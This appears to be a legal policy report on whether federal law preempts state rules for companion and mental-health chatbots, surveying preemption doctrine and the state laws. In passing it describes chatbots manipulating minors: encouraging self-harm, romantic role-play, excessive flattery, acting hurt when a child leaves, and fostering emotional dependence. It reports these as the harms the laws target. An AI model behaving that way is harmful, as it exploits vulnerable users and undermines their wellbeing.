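# Federal preemption versus state experimentation in regulating conversational AI harms

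## How federal law displaces state law

Many Americans now use chatbots for company or for help with their mental health. State legislators have responded with rules on chatbots that encourage self-harm, sexualise conversations with minors, foster emotional dependence or pose as therapists. Some rules cover companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with a user. States are increasingly turning to these rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Other rules cover mental-health chatbots, which companies offer as therapy or emotional treatment. The duties fall mostly on the operator, the business that makes a chatbot available to users, even if another company built the underlying model. Several families have also sued operators after a child's death.

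Members of Congress and the White House are arguing over whether federal law should displace these state rules. Lawyers call this preemption, and people have fought over it in most large industries. According to *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), supporters of preemption usually want uniform national rules and trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to have room to experiment, and they value state governments' closeness to voters and state courts' power to compensate injured people.

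### The Supremacy Clause

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution is the basis for preemption. It makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with them. To decide whether a federal statute preempts state law, judges ask what Congress intended, relying mainly on the statute's text.

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court therefore requires that a preemption clause be best read as granting rights to private parties or restricting them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, is worded as an order to states not to enact laws on airline prices, routes and services, but the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to do business free of such laws.

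### Express, field and conflict preemption

Suppose a state requires companion chatbot operators to notify users that they are talking to software, at the start of a conversation and every hour after that. Whether federal law displaces that rule depends on what Congress has done.

Congress might write into a chatbot statute that no state may impose disclosure requirements on operators, which would be express preemption. The clause would override a state's notice rule, and any dispute would be about what the clause means.

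Congress might instead build a complete federal system for companion chatbots, with licences, penalties and an agency that approves every screen a user sees, without mentioning the states. A court could then infer that Congress meant to leave the states no room to regulate. This doctrine, called field preemption, displaces even state rules that copy federal ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a state crime to violate the federal requirement to carry alien registration papers. Judges are slow to infer field preemption, however, and detailed regulation alone does not prove it, because Congress and its agencies often regulate in great detail without meaning to exclude the states.

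Conflict preemption applies when state and federal law clash, even if federal law does not regulate the whole field. The clearest clash is impossibility, when no one can obey both laws. If a federal agency required operators to show one approved notice when a user opens an account, and forbade all others, no operator could also obey a state that required a different notice. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil, which would preempt a state ban on selling those with less than 8 percent.

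The Court calls impossibility a "demanding defense", but it has rejected two arguments against it. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), makers of generic drugs could not change their warning labels on their own, and the Court found the state claims preempted even though the makers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration for help. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it reached the same result even though the manufacturer could have stopped selling the drug. So a state could not save the notice rule by arguing that the operator can withdraw its chatbot from the state. The result is different if federal law lets the company add warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a failure-to-warn suit to proceed because a brand-name manufacturer could have strengthened its label without prior approval.

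Obstacle preemption applies when a company could obey both federal and state law, but the state's rule would frustrate what Congress was trying to do. Suppose Congress told the agency to let operators choose between a banner and a spoken reminder, to find out which one users notice. An operator could add the state's hourly message to either, but a court might still hold that the state had spoiled the experiment. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress had imposed its own sanctions, and the Court thought the state's extra pressure upset their "calibration of force".

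Obstacle preemption is the most contested of these doctrines because judges have to reconstruct a statute's purpose. Justice Thomas rejects it outright, and Justice Gorsuch joined him in 2020, though Adkins and colleagues described theirs as a minority view in 2023. The doctrine also matters to anyone drafting a chatbot bill, because a state rule outside the wording of an express preemption clause can still be preempted as an obstacle to federal purposes.

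### Floors, ceilings, savings clauses and moratoriums

A federal statute that requires a notice at the start of each conversation sets a floor if it lets states require more, so a state law requiring an hourly reminder remains in force. If the statute instead makes the opening notice the most that any state may require, it sets a ceiling and preempts the state law.

Real statutes can be harder to label. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the think tank Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) presents the Clean Air Act as a model of the federal floor. But the Act forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, and California needed a federal waiver for its stricter ones.

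A savings clause preserves named kinds of state law. Congress may use one to protect stricter state rules, or to provide that a company can still be liable for damages even if it obeys the federal rule. The wording of such a clause decided the Supreme Court case *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his stopped tractor-trailer, and he sued the broker that had hired the trucking company despite its poor safety rating. Federal law bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of truckers and brokers, but it preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". All nine justices agreed that this exception saved the suit, because choosing a trucking company with care concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

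Drafters of federal AI bills often include an exception for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. The exception would not protect the notice rule, but it would probably protect an ordinary negligence suit. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify, since it bars copying an artist's voice with any technology but legislators plainly passed it because of AI. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, by the legal research group LawAI, reports no case law that does much to show how courts would classify such laws, and predicts that different courts will reach different answers.

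A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing laws for a set time. Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it on July 1, 2025. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets that decision as a clear rejection. If the section had become law, the state could not have enforced its notice rule for ten years, and no federal law would have required operators to give notice instead.

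The legal distinction between a moratorium and preemption is weaker than Alvarez suggests. Alvarez argues that preemption replaces a state law with a federal one, while a moratorium only pauses it. But a moratorium passed by Congress would bind the states through the same Supremacy Clause, and preemption does not always bring a replacement. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control over air fares and routes and also barred the states from regulating them. LawAI objects instead to the breadth of the 2025 moratorium text. The airline act left alone state law on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licences, whereas the moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI.

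### What the words of a clause reach

"Related to" is the broadest of the common preemption phrases. The Supreme Court asks whether a state law has a "connection with" the federal subject or makes "reference to" it, and a significant indirect effect can be enough of a connection. In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008), the Court held that a federal clause about trucking services displaced a state tobacco law because it required sellers to use carriers that checked who received the package. A federal clause preempting all state laws "relating to companion chatbots" would cover the notice rule, and probably state rules on age checks and crisis referrals too. It would not cover laws whose effect is "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". It is hard to predict where courts will draw that line, and Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in *Montgomery*, called phrases like this "somewhat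 elastic".

A clause that preempts state law only where a federal rule is "covering" the same subject displaces less state law than a broader clause would. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), the Court held that a federal rule covers a subject only if it "substantially subsume[s]" it. A claim that a train had run too fast failed because federal speed limits subsumed that subject, but a claim about a poorly marked crossing survived because federal rules on grade crossings did not subsume the adequacy of warning devices. Under this test, a federal rule on age checks would leave a state chatbot notice rule in place, while a detailed federal rule on chatbot disclosures would displace it.

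Many federal statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. If federal law required a different notice, such a clause would preempt a state's hourly reminder even though an operator could easily show both. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about California slaughterhouse rules in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). The state could keep a rule that matched the federal one, and could normally let injured people sue for damages when an operator broke it.

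A clause that preempts only state laws that "conflict with" the federal statute, or are "inconsistent" with it, ordinarily displaces the least state law. The notice rule stands as long as operators can obey both it and the federal rule without defeating the statute's purpose. In some consumer statutes, Congress has added that a state law is not inconsistent if it protects consumers better, which makes the federal rule a minimum. The clause's reach also depends on what the state law must conflict with. In its December 2025 order, quoted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), the White House requested a bill to preempt state AI laws that "conflict with the policy" of the order. That policy is a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and almost any state rule that costs operators money could be said to conflict with it.

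The noun in the clause matters as well as the verb. When Congress bars state "requirements", courts normally read the word to include duties enforced through lawsuits. When Congress barred "a law or regulation" on boat safety, the Supreme Court held in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) that injured people could still sue. This difference decided *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), over the weedkiller Roundup. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Court held that a suit over a missing cancer warning would impose a labelling requirement beyond the federal one, and therefore could not proceed. A chatbot statute that barred state "requirements" might block the families' lawsuits as well as the notice rule.

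### The presumption against preemption

When a federal statute is unclear, states traditionally cite *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947). In that case, the Supreme Court said it would assume Congress had not displaced the states' historic police powers (their general authority over health, safety and welfare) "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The state side still lost most of the case, because Congress had made federal authority over licensed grain warehouses "exclusive". The Court found that purpose clear enough to defeat claims about unfair prices and unsafe elevators.

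The Court has applied the presumption unevenly ever since, sometimes calling it a cornerstone and sometimes deciding preemption cases without mentioning it. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it suggested that the presumption does not apply when Congress has written an express preemption clause. According to Adkins and colleagues, four federal appeals courts (the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits) have since stopped applying it in express preemption cases. The Third Circuit still applies it in areas that states have historically regulated.

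Protecting children and licensing therapists are among the most traditional state functions. If Congress passed a chatbot statute that didn't mention the states, the presumption against preemption would help a state defend its notice rule. If the statute included an ambiguous express preemption clause, the same rule might fare better in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth.

### Why an executive order is not enough

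Article VI does not list presidential orders among the sources of supreme law. The Supreme Court restated the point in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case unrelated to AI. Winston Hencely, a soldier, had sued the military contractor responsible for supervising a suicide bomber who fractured his skull at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Six justices held that federal law did not bar the suit. Justice Thomas wrote that any federal right or restriction that displaces state law has to come from the Constitution or a valid statute. The Court left standing a narrow doctrine for "uniquely federal interests", such as government procurement, but a dispute between a family and a chatbot company is far removed from those interests.

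A federal agency can displace state law by regulation only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) notes that Congress has given the president no such power over state AI laws. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2026), though more sympathetic to federal control, also calls Congress the only branch that can preempt broadly. A president can still tell officials to sue states or to look for grants they may lawfully withhold, and a state legislature may retreat under that pressure even though its law remains valid.

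### One state and the national market

Operators also complain that one large state can in effect regulate the whole country. Chatbots are offered nationwide, so a company that must show an hourly notice in that state may find it cheaper to show the notice everywhere. The constitutional version of this complaint relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not unduly restrict that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law.

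In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), out-of-state producers unsuccessfully challenged California's ban on selling whole pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) interprets the decision as a refusal to strike down state laws automatically because they affect business elsewhere, so long as they do not discriminate against outsiders.

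That holding leaves in place an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* could not agree on how to apply the test, and Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, describes a "tangle" of majority and plurality opinions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used the burden argument against state AI laws. Bullock thinks this argument would probably fail, because *Pike* concerned a rule meant to promote Arizona's cantaloupe growers, and the Court took care to distinguish safety laws. Bullock had in mind laws on the most advanced AI models, but a notice rule meant to protect children looks at least as much like a safety law. A state that imposed the notice on out-of-state operators but exempted its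 own would very likely lose in court.

Software also differs from pork in a way that helps the states, because an operator that can tell where a user is can show the hourly notice in one state and leave it out in the next. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws depends partly on how reliably companies can do this. An operator that shows the notice nationwide because one version is cheaper to run than two can complain to Congress, but it has a weak case in court.

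## State laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All require operators to tell users that they are talking to software, and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. Ten add stricter rules for minors, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Three are already in force, and the other nine take effect during 2027. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives several of the exact dates.

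| State | In force from | Chatbots covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 5, 2025 | Those that sustain a relationship |
| California | January 1, 2026 | Those that sustain a relationship |
| Hawaii | By September 2026 | Those that sustain a relationship |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Most that simulate conversation |
| Oregon | January 1, 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship |
| Washington | January 1, 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship |
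| Idaho | July 1, 2027 | Most that simulate conversation |
| Nebraska | July 1, 2027 | Most that simulate conversation |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Most that simulate conversation |
| Iowa | 2027 | Most that simulate conversation |
| Georgia | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship |

Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53 percent of them from Democrats and 46 percent from Republicans. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed one such bill.

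California has already rewritten its law, SB 243. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a much longer set. The legislature named the act after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

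For the first half of 2027, neither act appears to require operators to give known minors a break reminder or to keep sexual material from them. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no delayed start for the deletion of these duties, and most California statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year. The main replacement duties do not begin until July 1, 2027. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

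### Which chatbots count

The twelve states define coverage in roughly three ways. California's definition depends on what a system can do. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a capability test may cover general-purpose assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps that nobody sells as companions.

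The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines companion chatbots much as California's law does, but leaves out the words about social needs. It exempts customer-service bots unless they both sustain a relationship and produce responses likely to stir emotion. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily end up running a regulated companion.

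New York's test depends on how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it remembers a user between sessions or starts emotional conversations itself. Colorado's test is the broadest. It covers any AI system open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the legislature's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), and does not require a relationship between the chatbot and the user. A homework helper with no memory or personality could fall under Colorado's law but not New York's.

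Eichen and Leong (2026) find in *Chatbot laws* that the state laws are "more alike than they are different", but they call scope the most consequential difference. They group Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska with Colorado, and Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut to that group. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, includes a test based on whether a company designs or markets its product as a companion.

### Reminders and crisis protocols

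New York, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours, for all users, that the chatbot is not human, according to MultiState. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require this three-hour reminder only for minors, as SB 243 does for now. Washington and Connecticut require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. MultiState lists Colorado among the states with a three-hour rule for all users, but a July 2026 fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly gives no interval for minors, describing only a duty on operators to disclose "persistently, repetitively, or responsively".

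California requires operators to notify adults that a chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Washington requires the notice regardless, and operators there must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human when a user asks.

Every state with a companion chatbot law requires operators to maintain a crisis protocol, and most prohibit offering the chatbot without one. At a minimum, the protocol must detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a hotline or text line. Washington and Georgia also cover eating disorders, while Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. Oregon goes further than most by requiring operators to offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice to users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

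### Extra rules for minors

SB 243's rules on sexual content covered only visual material and statements directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so text-only sexual role-play might have fallen outside them. Washington's legislature included "suggestive dialogue" and added a list of eight manipulative techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. These include building a romantic bond with a minor and acting hurt when the minor tries to leave. The list is open-ended, so an unlisted technique could still break the law.

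SB 1119 lists fourteen chatbot behaviors. Many match Washington's list, but some go further, such as claiming to be conscious, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, and flattering the child out of proportion to the context. Colorado bans points and rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting and requires measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence.

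Rules protecting minors depend on the operator knowing which users are minors. Washington does not require operators to find out. Its rules for minors apply when the operator knows a user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. The statute does not define "knows", and BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) predicts disputes over its meaning. Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. From 2027, California will let operators either rely on an age signal from the user's operating system or app store, or treat every user as a child.

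California will also give parents the most control. By default, a child will get one hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications off and the chatbot's memory of past conversations restricted. Only a parent with a linked account can change those settings. Colorado requires tools for managing a minor's privacy and account settings, but the summary of its act mentions no time limits.

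### Reporting and enforcement

California, Washington, Oregon and Colorado require some form of annual reporting. Operators in Washington publish their protocols and number of crisis referrals on their websites, while those in Colorado report to the attorney general.

The states differ more over who can sue. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek $15,000 for each day of violation. California, Oregon and Washington let injured users sue under the statute themselves, which is known as a private right of action. In Oregon and under California's SB 243, a successful user gets actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In Washington, a court may triple actual damages, up to $25,000, according to BakerHostetler.

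SB 1119 adds duties but makes it harder for a child to sue over them. A child must show actual harm and can no longer claim the $1,000 minimum award. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The bill history kept by CalMatters (2026) shows that an earlier version required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors and let families seek punitive damages. Legislators removed both provisions before passage but kept a savings clause, so the act does not displace an ordinary negligence suit.

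Many of these statutes require only "reasonable" measures, and operators have had little guidance on what that means. On August 11, 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that list factors for judging compliance. Tobey and colleagues report that these include whether effective safeguards were available and whether the operator tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records. The public had until October 26 to comment. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence regulators and courts elsewhere, because no other state with a companion chatbot law has comparable guidance. They advise companies on AI compliance, but their prediction is plausible because several states use almost the same words.

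### One chatbot in four states

Suppose a 15-year-old uses the same companion chatbot in California, Washington, Colorado and Connecticut once all four states' laws are fully in force. She chats for ninety minutes, asks the chatbot to be her boyfriend, and then writes that she wants to hurt herself.

In California, a companion chatbot's operator either learns a child's age bracket from her phone or treats her as a child by default. She sees periodic notices, in language suited to her age, that she is talking to AI. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest. The session ends after an hour unless a parent has changed the limit, so it may end before she mentions self-harm that day. If she does mention it, the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service.

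If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must also either notify a linked parent or give the girl a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher describes this duty as an obligation to alert parents, which is stricter than the text. If the operator knows that she has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must try to tell a parent.

In Washington, the protections for a 15-year-old who spends ninety minutes in role-play with a chatbot boyfriend depend largely on whether the operator knows her age. If it does, it must notify her that the chatbot is AI at the start and again after an hour, and it must take reasonable measures against the romantic role-play. If it doesn't, and the chatbot is not aimed at minors, the law treats her as an adult. She then gets only the first notice, and the statute does not prohibit the role-play. In both cases, the operator must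 give her the crisis referral, but no one has to tell her parents.

In Colorado, the operator must estimate her age, so it cannot rely in the same way on not knowing it. It must also tell her that she is talking to AI, and it may not reward her for staying. It is less clear whether a chatbot that plays her boyfriend "simulates emotional dependence", and it could probably play a mild version of that role without producing anything sexually explicit. Her message about self-harm triggers the crisis protocol, which must include a procedure for escalating severe or repeated warning signs.

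Connecticut may bar operators from offering companion chatbots to minors at all. Tobey and colleagues describe a ban that applies if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. This standard is much harder to meet than a requirement to take reasonable measures. A persistent teenager can push a general-purpose language model into most kinds of conversation, so an operator could comply with the other three states' laws and still violate Connecticut's.

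An operator can avoid some of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. A notice at the start and every hour after that would satisfy Washington, and very likely the other three states. California's time limits violate no other state's rules, and an operator could combine the lists of banned techniques. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warned operators that complying with California's law would not be enough in Washington or Oregon, but SB 1119 has since narrowed the gap considerably.

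Other duties differ between states without conflicting, and an operator must perform each one. Treating every user as a child is enough in California, but Colorado still requires operators to estimate age. California requires independent audits, and the states require crisis information in different places. These duties cost money and will burden a small operator more than OpenAI.

None of the duties described here prevents an operator from obeying another. No state requires an operator to serve minors, so a company that reliably kept 15-year-olds out could comply in all four states. That is a drastic way to comply, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bartlett*. But an operator that can tell where its users are can take the milder step of withdrawing from minors only in Connecticut.

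The state laws come closest to contradicting each other on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. Oregon requires its "additional intervention" for such a user to draw on clinical expertise, while California forbids most chatbots to attempt to treat a child's mental health and Connecticut restricts mental health services. An operator using one script nationwide would have to word the intervention very carefully.

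### Whether the measures work

Nine of the twelve laws had not taken effect by September 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. Legislators also gave little explanation for the numbers they chose. Neither SB 243 nor Washington's HB 2225 cites a study for its one-hour or three-hour interval.

The case for reminders rests on a finding in the Washington act that chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors. A notice could correct that confusion, but it is less clear that one would help a teenager who knows the chatbot is software and is attached to it anyway. Restrictions on romance, flattery and session length address attachment more directly, and the newer laws rely on them more.

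Crisis referrals help only if the system recognises distress and the user then contacts the service. The Future of Privacy Forum observed in early 2026 that most proposed safeguards were reactive, and that no bill it tracked would set session limits or automatically end a risky conversation. SB 1119 has since introduced session limits. Few of the laws set a scientific standard for detecting distress. Tobey and colleagues say that only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws refer to clinical practice, citing Hawaii's requirement of "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but SB 243 contains the same phrase.

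Starting July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires each operator to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. Operators must also report their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for prohibiting certain chatbot responses about it. The office must post data from the reports online.

The statute allows nothing else in the reports, so they will be hard to interpret. If one operator reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 4,000, the first might have more users, more distressed users, or a filter that flags song lyrics. Readers can't calculate a referral rate because the reports omit the number of users, and they can't tell whether anyone called the hotline because the reports include no follow-up. Washington's published counts will have the same problem.

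The audits under SB 1119 should be more informative, because auditors must document how the operator tested whether its safeguards work. But existing chatbots do not need a first audit until January 1, 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary. Researchers will need other data to learn whether these laws prevent harm.

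### Who wrote the bills

The laws resemble one another partly because legislators worked from similar texts. *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, describes bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho as closely related to Oregon's law, with changes that favoured companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have helped Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue and narrowly defined when an operator had to treat a user as a minor.

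Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google drafted it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill. The group criticised Hawaii's test for minors, saying it could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products.

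Five of the six states later passed a law. Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee, but the state enacted a Conversational AI Safety Act in April under a different bill number. The companies did not get everything they wanted, because Colorado's final act requires operators to estimate age, which removes much of the benefit of a narrow test for minors.

Google's public position overlaps with these laws. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, the company asks for federal rules that require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban "gamified rewards" and require protocols for self-harm. OpenAI backed SB 1119 in its final form. Advocacy groups also supply bill text, such as the *People-First Chatbot Bill* that the privacy organisation EPIC offers legislators. State lawmakers routinely use ready-made text, and the exemptions deserve more scrutiny than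 the copying, but copying does weaken the claim that twelve states are running twelve experiments.

### The First Amendment

Operators can also challenge these laws as restrictions on speech, whatever Congress does about preemption. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) noted that many state laws on children's online safety have faced First Amendment challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking part of an earlier California law, which required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement probably compelled speech. SB 1119 also makes operators assess and document risks to children, so a challenger would likely start with that requirement.

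The Future of Privacy Forum raises the same concern about recurring notices and about reports on users' suicidal statements. Of these duties, the requirement to tell users that a chatbot is not human looks the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states latitude to require plain factual disclosures in advertising, and the non-human notice states a plain fact. California's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion.

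Rules on what a chatbot may tell a child are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A ban on excessive praise or expressions of romantic interest depends on the content of the words, so an operator can argue that it restricts protected speech. States will answer that they are regulating the design of a product. Colorado's legislators tried to reduce the risk by adding that their act does not authorise content moderation that violates the US Constitution. California and Washington included severability clauses, so the crisis protocols could remain in force if a court struck down the limits on praise.

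## State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots

Several companion chatbot laws forbid chatbots from posing as therapists. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states that have also passed separate laws on mental-health chatbots, and a Colorado act missing from their list brings the total to at least nine. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first of these laws in 2025. Illinois banned AI therapy, Nevada restricted what companies may claim and what they may build, and Utah allowed mental-health chatbots under rules on disclosure, data and advertising.

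### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on August 1, 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, and the word "improve" could cover an app that only promises to ease everyday stress. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience, and self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy. The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

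Illinois also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the result. The law's definition of "licensed professional" leaves out physicians. Legislators may have wanted to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but the definition, read literally, also excludes psychiatrists from those who may provide therapy.

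Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 1, 2025, bars a company from stating or implying that its AI system can provide professional mental health care. The company may not call the system a therapist, counsellor or doctor, or knowingly program it to make such claims. The law also bars companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do anything that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) therefore groups Nevada with Illinois as states that prohibit AI therapy. Nevada's penalties, up to $15,000 per violation, are higher than Illinois's.

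The words "specifically programmed" in Nevada's law probably exclude a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even if many people confide in it. Illinois has no such limit, so it is harder to tell whether an assistant that comforts a grieving user there is providing therapy. Nevada also permits advertising for self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care. A company could probably promote exercises for low mood, but would break the law by promoting the same exercises as professional treatment for depression.

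Nevada lets clinicians use AI only for administrative work and bars public schools from using it to do a counsellor's mental health work. The state must also publish advice for people who turn to AI during a mental health crisis, which suggests that legislators expected some people to do so despite these restrictions.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. It applies only if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The act does not cover scripted meditation exercises or tools that only match people with human therapists.

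In Utah, a company that offers a mental-health chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell what users type, and it may share their health information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that follows federal health privacy rules. It must clearly label any advertisement in the conversation and may not use a person's messages to choose which products to advertise. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

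None of these mandatory rules requires a crisis protocol. Utah encourages one through an affirmative defence, which the company must prove. To qualify, the company must file a written safety policy with the state, follow it, and keep records on its models and training data. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the chatbot responds to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

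The defence applies only when Utah brings an action for unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing code, such as practising therapy without a licence. A company that sold users' messages would still face fines, and an injured user could still sue for negligence.

### Later laws mostly follow Illinois

None of the states that legislated in 2026 adopted Utah's approach. The dates below come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), except Delaware's, which comes from a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

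| State | In force from | Closest model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | April 23, 2026 | None of the three | Denies AI certain medical licences and titles |
| Vermont | June 17, 2026 | Illinois | Lets private parties sue |
| Tennessee | July 1, 2026 | Nevada | Restricts claims but not products |
| Maine | July 29, 2026 | Illinois | Treats violations as unfair trade practices |
| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | Illinois | Allows AI in live sessions with a therapist |
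| Rhode Island | January 1, 2027 | Illinois | Exempts tools cleared by federal regulators |

The Maine Legislature's statute, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the core of the Illinois ban, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) adds an exception under which a therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client while all three interact in real time.

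Vermont's ban may cover fewer products than Illinois's. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services as those delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and defines a therapeutic decision as a final clinical judgement about diagnosis or treatment. The operator of a chatbot that offers sympathy but never decides on a treatment could argue that the ban does not apply.

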